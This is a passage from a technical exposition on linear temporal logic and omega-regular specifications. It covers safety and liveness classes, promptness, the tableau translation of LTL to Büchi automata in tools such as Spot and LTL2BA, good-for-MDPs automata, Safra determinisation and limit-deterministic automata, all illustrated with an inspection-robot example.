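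*Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, part of the documentation for the automata library Spot, classifies the 55 LTL templates for Dwyer and colleagues' patterns. The most precise class is safety for 37 templates, recurrence for 12, and another class for only 6. These counts don't reflect how often engineers use each template. In Dwyer and colleagues' own survey, the most common pattern was response, which is not a safety property.

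### Absolute liveness

Some liveness properties are also absolutely live. A non-empty property P is absolutely live if putting any finite word in front of any trace in P gives another trace in P, so earlier events, however bad, cannot make a satisfying trace fail. Kazemi and colleagues note that a satisfiable LTL formula φ is absolutely live exactly when φ is equivalent to Fφ. The formulas F s, GF c and FG k are absolutely live. An argument of Alpern and Schneider's shows that the response formula G(a → F s) is not. The trace ∅^ω satisfies it because the trace has no alarms, but putting {a} in front gives {a}∅^ω, which violates it.

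Kazemi and colleagues need absolute liveness for learners that learn from a single endless run without resets. Such a learner will make mistakes early on, and these don't affect whether it satisfies an absolutely live objective. But this requirement excludes every safety property that forbids anything, since adding a forbidden prefix to an acceptable trace makes it violate the property. They observe that one can replace any specification φ by Fφ. For the robot, F(G¬h ∧ G(a → F s)) would allow any finite number of trips through the hazard zone before the good behaviour begins. That may be tolerable while the robot learns if the hazard is a wet floor, but it clearly isn't if the hazard is explosive gas.

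### The case for specifications over endless behaviour

The argument that omega-regular properties suit systems like the robot has four premises:

1. The system has no planned end.
2. Some of its requirements concern what keeps happening.
3. Finite memory is enough to judge whether a trace meets them.
4. The class is closed under the Boolean operations and decidable, so engineers can combine requirements and have a machine check them.

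Infinite traces are useful even though no machine runs forever, because nobody knows the last step in advance. If an engineer fixes a lifetime of N steps, an alarm that sounds at step N makes the robot violate its specification whatever the robot does. A controller built for exactly N steps may also let the battery run flat as step N approaches. Infinite traces remove such effects, which makes them suitable for process control or plant inspection. A finite-trace logic is the better choice for tasks that do end, and Kazemi and colleagues give a maze and a game of tic-tac-toe as examples.

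The abstraction has a drawback when chance is involved. Suppose each trip carries a one-in-a-billion risk of entering the hazard zone and the robot makes 10,000 trips a year for 30 years. The chance that it ever enters the zone in that time is about 0.03%. But over an endless run it enters with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0, the same as for a robot that takes a 1% risk on every trip. To tell these robots apart, an engineer has to specify a finite lifetime, at least for this part of the requirement.

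### "Eventually" and the million-year delay

The second premise holds for requirements such as answering alarms, but LTL's "eventually" has no deadline and so allows any finite delay. No finite log of the robot's operation could show a violation of G(a → F s). Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009), in *From liveness to promptness*, find this troubling because designers tend to read F θ as "θ within k steps" for some k they haven't determined, and often will not accept a system whose delay has no bound.

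If the deadline is known, the formula can include it. With F≤k θ for "θ holds within k steps", the three-step deadline for inspections becomes G(a → F≤3 s). This is a safety property, because a missed deadline is visible as soon as it passes. If every "eventually" had a deadline, the whole specification would be a safety property and would not need liveness. Manna and Pnueli concede that a simpler language of conditions on finite words would be enough for such a specification. They regard liveness as the only justification for the extra complexity of temporal logic.

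This is a serious objection, and a deadline is probably the better requirement for a finished plant with measured travel times. Early in a design, however, the engineer may not know how fast the robot drives or how long a model step lasts, and a guessed deadline would either rule out good designs or allow bad ones.

Prompt-LTL is a compromise that adds an operator F_P, "prompt eventually", which requires a bound without naming it. As Kupferman and colleagues define it, a system satisfies a formula if, for some k, it satisfies the formula with every F_P replaced by F≤k. The same k must work for every alarm in every run of the system. If the robot takes one step to answer its first alarm, two for the next, then three, and so on, it satisfies G(a → F s) but not G(a → F_P s). The syntax in *Prompt Delay* (2016) does not allow F_P on the left of an implication, so it can express a guarantee that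 the system is prompt but not an assumption that the environment is.

If a model with N states satisfies G(a → F s) on every run, then every alarm waits fewer than N steps. If an alarm could wait N steps, the system would have to pass through some state twice during the wait, and it could then repeat that loop forever and never inspect the site. This bound is reasonable for the seven-state robot, whose longest wait is three steps, but nearly useless for real software. A program with a single 64-bit counter can have so many states that, at one step a second, the bound is far longer than a million years.

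The automatic bound also disappears once the proof relies on fairness. At the forklift junction, strong fairness rules out the run in which the robot waits forever, but still allows waits of any finite length. The design alone then cannot guarantee *promptness*. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) argues that if a scheduler can delay a process without limit, non-trivial prompt specifications are achievable only under bounded fairness, which caps the delay.

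### Requirements that need unbounded memory

The finite-memory premise fails for some sensible requirements. Suppose people pass one at a time through the door of the hazard zone, and the door may lock only when everybody has left. Let i mean somebody enters, o somebody leaves, and l the door locks. Whenever l holds, the number of i's so far must equal the number of o's. This is a safety property, since no later event can undo the violation of locking somebody in. But if there is no limit on how many people can be inside, it is not omega-regular.

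If a Büchi automaton with N states recognised the property, it would have to accept the trace {i}ⁿ{o}ⁿ{l}∅^ω for every n from 0 to N, in which n people enter, n people leave and the door locks. There are N + 1 such traces but only N states, so for some m < n the accepting runs are in the same state just after the last person enters. The automaton would therefore also accept {i}ⁿ{o}ᵐ{l}∅^ω, in which the door locks with n − m people still inside.

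Promptness is also outside the class when stated for single traces. On a trace of the form uv^ω, the property "for some k, every alarm gets its inspection within k steps" agrees with G(a → F s), because no new waiting times appear once the loop v has begun. Two omega-regular properties that agree on all such traces are equal, but these two differ on a trace with ever longer waits, so the prompt version is not omega-regular. The reason is the automata's acceptance condition, which, as Almagor, Hirshfeld and Kupferman (2010) observe in *Promptness in ω-regular automata*, depends only on which states a run visits infinitely often and puts no limit on the time between visits.

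Requirements that involve counting are usually omega-regular in practice because a physical limit bounds the count. If a hazard zone holds at most 20 people, for example, an automaton can track the 21 possible numbers. Such a requirement can also be expressed in LTL, because an automaton that counts up and down to a fixed limit is counter-free. First-come-first-served service, which Alpern and Schneider list as a safety property, can likewise be checked by a finite automaton if the queue has a maximum length, although the number of states grows quickly with that length. Statistical requirements, such as answering 99% of alarms within a minute, are harder to make omega-regular.

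### What decidability costs

Closure and decidability are proven, but how much they help depends partly on how hard the decision problem is. Deciding whether an LTL formula has any satisfying trace is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the formula's length. First-order logic over the steps of a trace can express exactly the same properties, but its decision problem is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time. The choice of notation can therefore matter more than the choice of class of properties. Wolper's extension of LTL, which adds operators defined by simple grammars, can express the heartbeat requirement and is no harder to decide than LTL.

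Even the basic emptiness test can automatically detect that a list of requirements is contradictory before anyone has designed a robot. Suppose the robot must never enter the hazard zone, G¬h, and must eventually visit the alarm site after every alarm, G(a → F s). If the plant's only alarm site is inside the hazard zone, G(s → h), and the engineer expects at least one alarm, F a, then no trace satisfies all four formulas.

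## Translating a formula into a Büchi automaton

Checking a list of requirements for contradictions, like most other uses of a specification, starts with turning the formula into an automaton. An engineer could do this by hand for a formula as short as the robot's, but a program can do it for any LTL formula. The standard approach is to translate the formula into an automaton, then analyse that automaton together with the system. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) traces this approach to a 1986 paper by Vardi and Wolper. Their construction was simple to state but always produced a huge automaton. *Simple On-the-fly Automatic Verification of Linear Temporal Logic* (Gerth, Peled, Vardi and Wolper, 1995) gave a version that creates states only as needed. *Fast LTL to Büchi Automata Translation* (Gastin and Oddoux, 2001) gave a faster method that uses a different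 kind of automaton as an intermediate step.

### Büchi and generalised Büchi acceptance

Formally, a Büchi automaton consists of:

- a finite set Q of states, one of which, q₀, is the start state
- a set A ⊆ Q of accepting states
- a set of transitions (q, L, q′), each of which allows a move from q to q′ on reading the label L, where L is a set of atomic propositions

A run on the trace σ₀σ₁σ₂… is an infinite sequence of states q₀q₁q₂… in which every (qᵢ, σᵢ, qᵢ₊₁) is a transition. If no transition from the current state matches the next label, the sequence cannot continue and is not a run. A run r is accepting if inf(r), the set of states that occur infinitely often in r, contains at least one state from A. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace is accepting.

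A generalised Büchi automaton has several accepting sets A₁, …, Aₖ instead of one. A run r is accepting if inf(r) contains at least one state from each set. If k = 0, every infinite run is accepting. This suits requirements with several parts that must each happen infinitely often, such as the patrol GF l₁ ∧ GF l₂.

Some tools attach the accepting sets to transitions rather than to states. *LTL translation improvements in Spot 1.0* (Duret-Lutz, 2014) shows that the automaton for a patrol of two locations then needs only one state, with one accepting set for the transitions that read l₁ and another for those that read l₂. The ordinary Büchi automaton in the same example has three states.

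### Obligations now and obligations later

The usual translation is called a tableau construction. Each state of the automaton stands for a set of obligations, which are formulas the rest of the trace must satisfy. The start state contains the whole formula.

The first step is to rewrite the formula in negation normal form, in which ¬ appears only directly in front of atomic propositions. This uses De Morgan's laws for ∧ and ∨, plus ¬X φ = X¬φ, ¬F φ = G¬φ, ¬G φ = F¬φ and ¬(φ U ψ) = ¬φ R ¬ψ. The last rule defines a new operator R, "release". Gerth and colleagues included it because pushing negations inwards without it could make the formula exponentially longer. The robot's response formula G(a → F s) becomes G(¬a ∨ F s). The construction then only has to keep track of formulas that must hold on the trace.

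The second step separates what must hold now from what must hold from the next step on. For "until", the expansion law does this:

p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q))

Either q holds now, which discharges the obligation, or p holds now and the same obligation passes to the next step. The other operators have similar laws:

- F q = q ∨ X F q
- G p = p ∧ X G p
- p R q = q ∧ (p ∨ X(p R q))

After expanding every obligation in a state, the program multiplies out the result into a list of options. Each option consists of a condition on the current label and a set of obligations for the next step. The program discards inconsistent options, such as one that requires both s and ¬s, and turns each of the others into a transition. It then repeats the process for every new set of obligations until no new sets appear. This terminates because every obligation is a subformula of the original formula, which has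 only finitely many subformulas.

### The response formula in two states

Write φ for G(¬a ∨ F s). Expanding it gives

φ = (¬a ∨ s ∨ X F s) ∧ X φ

so the start state {φ} has three options:

| Current label | Obligations for the next step |
|---|---|
| has no a | φ |
| has s | φ |
| any label | φ and F s |

The third option produces a new state, {φ, F s}, in which some alarm still needs an inspection. Expanding both of its obligations gives

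φ ∧ F s = (¬a ∨ s ∨ X F s) ∧ (s ∨ X F s) ∧ X φ

The first bracket is true whenever the second is, so it drops out, leaving (s ∨ X F s) ∧ X φ. If the label contains s, the next state can be {φ}. Whatever the label, the next state can also be {φ, F s} again. Neither state is new, so the automaton has only two states, {φ} and {φ, F s}, which we can call "nothing pending" and "alarm pending".

So far the automaton is nondeterministic. From "nothing pending", it can either stay there or move to "alarm pending" when it reads a label with no alarm. The move is never useful, because {φ, F s} requires everything that {φ} requires and more. One can therefore delete it, so that the automaton moves to "alarm pending" only on a label that has a but not s. Likewise, from "alarm pending" it always returns to "nothing pending" when it reads s. From each state, each label now leads to exactly one next state.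 Duret-Lutz describes how Spot, the automata library, gets the same effect by fixing a label first and then working out where it leads. This doesn't make every automaton deterministic, and the next section covers the formulas for which it fails.

### One accepting set for every "until"

The expansion law alone isn't enough to define p U q, because a run can satisfy it at every step without q ever holding. Weak until satisfies the same law, p W q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p W q)), but doesn't require q to hold eventually. The transitions therefore cannot distinguish U from W, so the automaton must use its accepting sets to distinguish them.

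For each subformula of the form p U q, the construction adds one accepting set, which contains every transition except those that postpone p U q. If a run takes on the obligation p U q and q never holds, every later transition postpones it again, so the run uses transitions from this set only finitely often and is not accepting. Gerth and colleagues attach labels to states, so their accepting sets contain states instead of transitions. "Always" and "release" need no accepting set, since a run may carry them forward forever.

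The response formula has one "until", because F s is short for true U s. Every transition into "alarm pending" postpones F s and no transition into "nothing pending" does, so we can move the accepting set from the transitions to the states and make "nothing pending" the accepting state.

### Adding the hazard zone

The robot's full requirement also includes G¬h, which expands to ¬h ∧ X G¬h. This adds the same obligation to both states and removes every option for a label that contains h. A run that reads h gets stuck, and this is already enough for the automaton to reject the trace. Often, though, it is convenient for the automaton to have a next state for every label, for instance when it runs alongside a robot that keeps driving. The usual solution is a sink: a rejecting state that the automaton can enter but never leave. The full automaton is:

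| State | Label has h | No h, has s | No h or s, has a | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pending (start, accepting) | hazard entered | nothing pending | alarm pending | nothing pending |
| Alarm pending | hazard entered | nothing pending | alarm pending | alarm pending |
| Hazard entered (sink) | hazard entered | hazard entered | hazard entered | hazard entered |

Take the robot that answers its first alarm and then breaks down, whose trace is ∅ {a} {a} {a} {s} {a}^ω. The automaton goes through these states:

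| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before reading | nothing pending | nothing pending | alarm pending | alarm pending | alarm pending | nothing pending | alarm pending |
| Label | ∅ | {a} | {a} | {a} | {s} | {a} | {a} |

The run never gets stuck, and every move is allowed. But it visits the accepting state only at steps 0, 1 and 5, then stays in "alarm pending" forever. This is the only run on the trace, so the automaton rejects. If the robot keeps taking the detour instead, each inspection brings the automaton back to "nothing pending", so it visits that state infinitely often and accepts. On the trace of the robot that strays on its second trip, ∅ {a} {s} {a, h} {s} …, the automaton enters the sink at the fourth label and stays there regardless of later inspections.

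### Two alarm sites and the counter

A formula with one "until" gives a generalised automaton with one accepting set, which is an ordinary Büchi automaton. The formula for two alarm sites, G(a₁ → F s₁) ∧ G(a₂ → F s₂), has two "until" operators, one in each F. Its automaton has four states, one for each combination of pending alarms, and two accepting sets. A₁ contains the states in which no alarm is pending at site 1, and A₂ contains those in which no alarm is pending at site 2.

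Neither of the two obvious ways to merge these into a single set works. If the set contains the states with nothing pending at either site, the automaton rejects the trace ({a₂, s₁} {a₁, s₂})^ω. The robot answers every alarm in this trace one step after it sounds, but a new alarm sounds at the other site in that same step, so one is always pending. If the set contains the states with nothing pending at one site or the other, the automaton can accept a trace in which the robot ignores site 2 forever.

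The solution is to add a counter that tracks which set the run must visit next. Each state of the new automaton is a pair (q, i), where q is a state of the generalised automaton and i is the value of the counter. If q is in Aᵢ, the next transition advances the counter to i + 1, or back to 1 if i = k. Otherwise the counter stays at i. The accepting states are the pairs (q, 1) with q in A₁. A run visits them infinitely often exactly when the counter keeps cycling, which happens exactly when the run visits every set infinitely often. If the robot stops visiting site 2, the counter eventually stays at 2. The new automaton has up to k times as many states, so the four states here become at most eight.

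### Why the automaton can be exponentially large

A formula with n subformulas has at most 2ⁿ sets of subformulas, and so at most 2ⁿ sets of obligations. The counter multiplies this by the number of "untils", which is at most n, so the automaton has at most n·2ⁿ states, which is 2^O(n).

For some formulas no construction can do much better. Suppose the robot must visit each of n checkpoints at least once, in any order, which is F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ. Any Büchi automaton for this formula needs at least 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten checkpoints, because its state must record which checkpoints the robot has already visited. For each set S of checkpoints, take a trace on which the robot first visits exactly those in S and then exactly the others. If the automaton had fewer than 2ⁿ states, the accepting runs for two different sets S and T would be in the same state when the first part ends. The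 automaton would then also accept the two traces with their second parts exchanged. But S and T differ in some checkpoint, and the robot never visits it on one of the exchanged traces, so that trace violates the formula.

The formula GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF p₁₀, which requires patrolling the same ten checkpoints forever, needs only 11 states. Since every checkpoint must be visited again, the automaton can check for them in a fixed order without tracking visits to the others. An automaton's size thus depends much more on how much it has to track than on how demanding the requirement is.

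Duret-Lutz also tests a hard case in which the formula requires the trace to list the successive values of an n-bit binary counter, bit by bit. The only trace that satisfies this formula repeats after n·2ⁿ steps, and the automaton needs a separate state for each step. Most of the translators Duret-Lutz considered could not translate the formula for even a four-bit counter within 15 minutes.

### Why it is usually small

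Most formulas that engineers write are far from this worst case. In negation normal form, the robot's full requirement has eight subformulas, counting ¬h and ¬a as one each. The first part of the bound therefore allows 2⁸ = 256 sets, but the automaton has only two states and a sink. Vardi and Wolper's original construction starts by creating a state for every consistent assignment of truth values to the subformulas. Gerth and colleagues create a state only when some transition leads to it, so most of these combinations never arise, although the worst case is still exponential.

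Even so, the tableau can build many states that it later discards. Gastin and Oddoux demonstrate this on the negation of a response formula with n fairness assumptions, (GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ) → G(q → F r). The formula has the same form as the robot's duty to answer alarms if the door keeps opening. With four assumptions, the model checker Spin, which used the algorithm of Gerth and colleagues, produced the same automaton as Gastin and Oddoux's program, LTL2BA. Spin took 9,600 seconds and nearly a gigabyte of memory, while LTL2BA took 0.06 seconds and 38 kilobytes.

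LTL2BA first builds an alternating automaton, which can be in several states at once and accepts only if it accepts from all of them. When φ and F s are both obligations, the automaton is in the state for φ and the state for F s together, so the combination needs no separate state. One state per temporal subformula is enough, so this automaton is no larger than the formula. It is also "very weak", meaning that from each state it can move only to the same state or to states for smaller subformulas. Each branch of a run therefore eventually stays in one state forever, and the run fails only if that state is an "until" for some branch. Gastin and Oddoux use this property to convert the alternating automaton into a generalised Büchi automaton with at most 2ⁿ states, where a standard conversion could need 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ.

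The program simplifies the automaton at each stage of construction by removing redundant transitions and merging states that have the same transitions. On the fairness formulas, this reduces the generalised automaton from 2ⁿ⁺¹ states to 2. Some exponential growth remains, and LTL2BA still took ten hours on the same machine to translate a formula with ten fairness assumptions. Babiak, Křetínský and colleagues later made this method faster and its automata even smaller in *LTL to Büchi Automata Translation*.

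### What Spot does at each stage

Spot is a free library that many verification tools use for this step. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), for example, uses it to turn LTL requirements into Büchi automata for controllers. Duret-Lutz, who maintains Spot, describes the translation in four stages:

1. Spot simplifies the formula. For example, it rewrites F F a as F a, which saves a state. Not every shorter or simpler-looking formula is easier to translate, so Duret-Lutz chose the rules to suit the next stage and dropped one from the literature that made the automata harder to build.
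2. It runs a tableau construction that puts the accepting sets on transitions. It stores the options of each state as a binary decision diagram, a data structure that gives equivalent Boolean formulas the same representation. If two states have the same diagram, Spot merges them. For GF c, the requirement that the robot keep returning to its charger, the states {GF c} and {GF c, F c} have the same options, so one state is enough.
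3. It cleans up the automaton. It removes states from which no accepting run is possible and merges states when it can show that this doesn't change which traces the automaton accepts. The robot's automaton has no "hazard entered" sink, because the tableau creates no transition for a label that contains h, but the user can ask for an automaton with a next state for every label.
4. If the user wants an ordinary Büchi automaton, Spot adds the counter. It skips this for the robot, whose requirement has only one accepting set.

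The user can also choose whether to prefer a small automaton or a deterministic one, since the two goals sometimes conflict. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut in version 2.15 for users who want a deterministic automaton. The shortcut directly produces the smallest automaton of its kind for formulas that are visibly built from safety and guarantee parts, such as G¬h but not G(a → F s).

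Duret-Lutz's 2014 benchmark shows how much the simplifications reduce the number of states. It contains 92 formulas from the literature and their negations. The 92 include the 55 templates for Dwyer and colleagues' patterns. LBT, a program that uses Gerth and colleagues' construction with almost no simplification, produced generalised automata with 8,415 states in total, or about 46 per formula. Spot's had 636, or between three and four per formula. For ordinary Büchi automata, the totals were 1,017 for LTL2BA and 678 for Spot.

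Translation tools don't always produce the smallest possible automaton. *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* (Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński, 2009) considered a formula that requires two sequences of three events, each sequence in its own order. The smallest automaton for this formula has 16 states, but LTL2BA produced one with 25 and the version of Spot available then produced one with 31. By version 1.0, Spot found the smallest automaton for all 100 formulas in the paper's test families.

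Spot's translator is available on its website, where an engineer can type in a formula and see its automaton. The site can also compare two formulas and, if they differ, produce a trace that satisfies only one of them. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) uses this feature to compare G(p → F q) with G p → F q. Spot finds a trace on which p holds at the second step and q does not hold then or later. That trace violates the first formula but can satisfy the second, which requires q only if p holds at every step. An engineer who had misplaced the brackets in the robot's response formula could use this comparison to find the mistake before building anything.

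For safety-critical work the translator also has to be correct, because an error in the automaton silently changes the requirement. In the 2014 benchmark, the translator Modella produced an incorrect automaton for one of the 184 formulas. Duret-Lutz catches such errors with a program that runs several translators on the same formulas and compares their results. *Verifying the LTL Translation via Very Weak Alternating Automata* (Jantsch and Norrish, 2018) gives a computer-checked proof that Gastin and Oddoux's method is correct.

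## When the automaton must be deterministic

Deleting a few useless transitions made the robot's automaton deterministic. For other formulas, the tableau construction leaves nondeterministic choices that cannot be removed. Whether these choices cause a problem depends on what determines the rest of the trace.

A nondeterministic automaton's guesses about the rest of a run are harmless in ordinary model checking. The model checker translates the negation of the requirement into an automaton and searches for a single run of the system that the automaton accepts. The search picks the system's steps and the automaton's steps together, so it can always choose a continuation that makes a guess right. When the next state is random, the automaton has to guess before that state is known. An opponent who picks the next state is worse, because the opponent can see the guess and then make it wrong.

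### The product of an MDP and an automaton

To find the probability that an MDP satisfies a specification, one runs the MDP and the automaton side by side. With L for the labelling function, the product is a new MDP with the following parts:

- Its states are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state, starting from the two start states.
- An action in (s, q) is a pair (m, q′), where m is an action of the MDP in s and the automaton can move from q to q′ on reading L(s).
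- This action leads to (s′, q′) with the probability that m leads from s to s′.
- A pair is accepting if its automaton state is.

The inspection robot has seven states and its automaton has three, so there are 21 pairs, 13 of which are reachable in the product. In two of these, the robot is at the alarm site, with the automaton in "alarm pending" in one and "hazard entered" in the other. A policy that depends only on the current pair can therefore choose different actions at the alarm site depending on whether the robot has entered a hazard.

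*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two quantities. The semantic satisfaction probability is the true value, the highest probability over all policies that the trace meets the specification. The syntactic satisfaction probability is the highest probability, over all policies for the product, that the run visits accepting pairs infinitely often. It can never exceed the semantic probability, because only traces that meet the specification have accepting runs. With a deterministic automaton the two are equal, because the policy has no choice of the next automaton state q′. With a nondeterministic automaton, the policy must also choose q′ knowing only the past, so the syntactic probability can be lower.

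### A coin toss that the product gets wrong

Every trace satisfies the formula X p ∨ X¬p, because p either holds or does not hold at the next step. If a fair coin decides whether p holds at step 1, the true satisfaction probability is still 1.

Translating the formula option by option gives an automaton whose start state has two moves on any label. One leads to a state that requires p next, and the other to a state that requires ¬p. The policy must choose between them at step 0, before the coin lands. Either choice is right half the time, and choosing at random doesn't help, so the probability computed from the product is 1/2.

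A good translator would simplify this formula to "true", but the problem isn't limited to such formulas. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) describes a small product in which the best guess succeeds with probability 2/3 even though every trace is acceptable. Hahn and colleagues give an automaton that accepts every trace but must keep guessing the next letter. Its guesses almost surely go wrong on an endless sequence of coin tosses, so the product gives a probability of 0.

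Underestimating a probability can make a system look safer than it is. An engineer who wants the lowest probability with which any policy meets φ usually computes the highest probability of ¬φ and subtracts it from 1. If the automaton for ¬φ guesses badly, the product underestimates the probability of a violation, so the calculation overestimates the probability of φ. For example, the negation of X p ∨ X¬p is a contradiction, but this calculation would give it a probability of 1/2 for the coin.

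### Why no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG p

The standard way to make an automaton on finite words deterministic is the subset construction, which tracks the set of all states the automaton could be in. Büchi automata have no equally simple method, because some omega-regular properties have no deterministic Büchi automaton. The usual example is FG p, which can express the requirement that the robot's position estimate eventually become accurate and stay accurate.

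A nondeterministic Büchi automaton for FG p needs only two states. It stays in "waiting" on any label until it guesses that p will hold from now on, then moves to the accepting state "settled", where it gets stuck if p ever fails. Now suppose some deterministic Büchi automaton D also recognises FG p.

1. D accepts {p}^ω, so its run reaches an accepting state after some number n₁ of steps.
2. The trace {p}^n₁ ∅ {p}^ω satisfies FG p too. Because D is deterministic, its run starts exactly as before and so visits the same accepting state. It must then visit an accepting state again, say n₂ steps after the ∅.
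3. Inserting another ∅ at that point and continuing in the same way gives the trace {p}^n₁ ∅ {p}^n₂ ∅ {p}^n₃ ∅ …

On this last trace, D visits accepting states infinitely often and therefore accepts it. But p fails infinitely often, so the trace violates FG p, which contradicts the assumption. The argument does not apply to a nondeterministic automaton, which can use a different run for each trace.

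Deterministic Büchi automata recognise exactly the recurrence properties in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. The robot's requirement therefore has a deterministic Büchi automaton, while FG p and a mixed requirement such as GF d → GF c do not.

### Rabin and parity acceptance

The remedy is to keep the automaton deterministic and use a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs (F₁, I₁), …, (Fₖ, Iₖ) of sets of states. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits Fᵢ only finitely often and Iᵢ infinitely often. An automaton for FG p needs only two states, "held" and "failed", which record whether p was true in the last label. Its single pair requires the run to visit "failed" only finitely often and "held" infinitely often.

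A parity condition gives every state a number called its colour. A run is accepting if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even (some authors use the largest). For FG p, "failed" gets colour 1 and "held" gets colour 2. For GF d → GF c, the automaton can use colour 0 when the robot is at its charger, colour 1 when the door is open and the robot is elsewhere, and colour 2 otherwise. If the robot keeps returning to its charger, the smallest recurring colour is 0 and the run is accepting. If it stops returning while the door keeps opening, the smallest is 1 and the run is rejecting. Every omega-regular property has a deterministic Rabin automaton and a deterministic parity automaton.

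The richer conditions take longer to analyse. Sickert and Křetínský note in *MoChiBA* that a model checker has to repeat part of its work on the product for the different sets that a run may visit only finitely often, whereas a Büchi condition needs a single pass.

### Safra's determinisation

In 1988, Shmuel Safra published the best-known method for turning any nondeterministic Büchi automaton into a deterministic Rabin automaton. It fixes a defect in the subset construction, which tracks the set of possible states but not which run reached each one. On the trace ({p} ∅)^ω, for example, the set for the FG p automaton alternates between {waiting, settled} and {waiting}. The accepting state "settled" appears infinitely often, but each time it belongs to a new run that gets stuck one step later, so no run is accepting.

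Safra's construction keeps a tree of sets of states. *From Nondeterministic Büchi and Streett Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2007), by Nir Piterman, explains that a node's children hold those of its states reached by runs that have already visited an accepting state. If a state is in two siblings, only the older one keeps it. Once the children together hold all of their parent's states, every run tracked by the parent has visited an accepting state, so the construction marks the parent and deletes the children. The Rabin condition holds if some node disappears only finitely often and is marked infinitely often.

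For a Büchi automaton with n states, there are at most 12ⁿn²ⁿ Safra trees, and the Rabin condition has n pairs. With ten states, the bound is about 6 × 10³⁰. Piterman's variant instead produces a parity automaton with O((n!)²) states and 2n colours, according to *Büchi Determinization Made Tighter* (Tian and Duan, 2014). *Determinization of Büchi Automata* (2019) describes Safra's construction as essentially optimal in the worst case.

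An LTL formula of length n can need a Büchi automaton of exponential size, and determinising that automaton adds a second exponential. Esparza and colleagues also object on practical grounds that a program can merge tableau states whose formulas are equivalent, but Safra's trees lose the information needed to do this.

### Guess once, then verify

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids most of the guessing and keeps the simple Büchi condition. It has an initial part with no accepting states and a deterministic accepting part, which a run never leaves once it enters. Unlike deterministic Büchi automata, these automata recognise every omega-regular property.

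Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, build one directly from a formula. Their construction rests on a simple fact about subformulas of the form Gψ. Such a formula may become true at some step, but from then on it stays true. On any trace there is therefore a step after which each "always" subformula either holds for good or never will. The automaton guesses when this step has come and which of the subformulas hold:

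1. In the initial part, the state is the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. After each label the automaton updates it by the expansion laws. It keeps every "or" intact instead of choosing a side, so this part involves no guessing.
2. At any time the automaton may jump to the accepting part without reading a label. The jump picks a set of "always" subformulas and guesses that they hold from now on. In the current formula, the automaton replaces each of these by "true" and every other "always" subformula by "false".
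3. In the accepting part, one deterministic monitor for each chosen Gψ checks that ψ holds at every step. Another monitor checks what is left of the main formula, which no longer contains any G.

A monitor for Gψ gets a new obligation at each step, because ψ must hold from every position in the input. It checks these obligations in batches. New obligations wait until the current batch is finished, and the monitor makes an accepting transition each time it finishes a batch. If it finishes infinitely many batches, the input satisfies every obligation.

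Wrong guesses can't make the automaton accept a trace that violates the specification. If the automaton guesses that Gψ holds when it does not, the monitor for Gψ eventually stops making accepting transitions. If it leaves out a Gψ that does hold, it replaces a true formula with "false", which in negation normal form can only make the remaining formula harder to satisfy.

For FG p, the only "always" subformula is G p. Guessing that it holds turns FG p into F true, which is simply true, so only the monitor for G p remains. Guessing that it doesn't hold turns FG p into F false, which can never be satisfied, so the program drops this jump. After simplification the automaton is:

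| State | Label has p | Label lacks p | Jump without reading a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | waiting | waiting | to settled |
| Settled (accepting) | settled | failed | none |
| Failed (sink) | failed | failed | none |

On the trace ∅ {p} ∅ {p}^ω, a run that jumps after the first label ends in "failed", while one that jumps after the third label accepts. In the product with an MDP, the jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the MDP's.

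### The Master Theorem

In *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, Esparza and colleagues extend this idea to guesses about "eventually" subformulas as well. By their Master Theorem, a trace satisfies φ exactly when one can choose a set X of subformulas built with "eventually" operators (such as F and U) and a set Y of subformulas built with "always" operators (such as G and W) that meet three conditions:

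1. At some step, the rest of the trace satisfies what remains of φ, simplified on the assumption that the formulas in X hold infinitely often and the other "eventually" subformulas never hold again.
2. Every formula in X does hold infinitely often, assuming that those in Y hold from some step on.
3. Every formula in Y does hold from some step on, assuming that those in X hold infinitely often.

Checking a formula uses only assumptions about its smaller subformulas, so the reasoning starts from formulas that need no assumptions. The last two conditions are therefore not circular.

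With Y empty, the robot's response formula G(¬a ∨ F s) gives two cases. If X contains F s, the first condition is trivially true and the second requires GF s, which means infinitely many inspections. If X is empty, F s becomes "false", and the first condition requires that, from some step on, no alarm is pending. Apart from the hazard zone, these are the same cases as in the omega-regular expression for the robot's requirement.

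A small family of deterministic automata can check each condition, and combining these automata gives the full translation. For a formula of length n, the translation produces a deterministic Rabin automaton with 2^2^O(n) states and at most 2ⁿ pairs, or a limit-deterministic automaton with 2^2^O(n) states. The same theorem gives an ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automaton with 2^O(n) states. Earlier direct translations of full LTL to Rabin automata had triply exponential bounds.

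*A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (Azzopardi, Lidell and Piterman, 2024) extends the theorem to formulas with past operators such as "yesterday" and "since", again producing an automaton of double-exponential size. *A Naturally-Colored Translation from LTL to Parity and COCOA* (Ehlers and Khalimov, 2024) translates LTL into a chain of co-Büchi automata, which accept a trace if a run visits certain states only finitely often. A trace satisfies the formula when an even number of automata in the chain accept it.

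### The double-exponential bound and typical sizes

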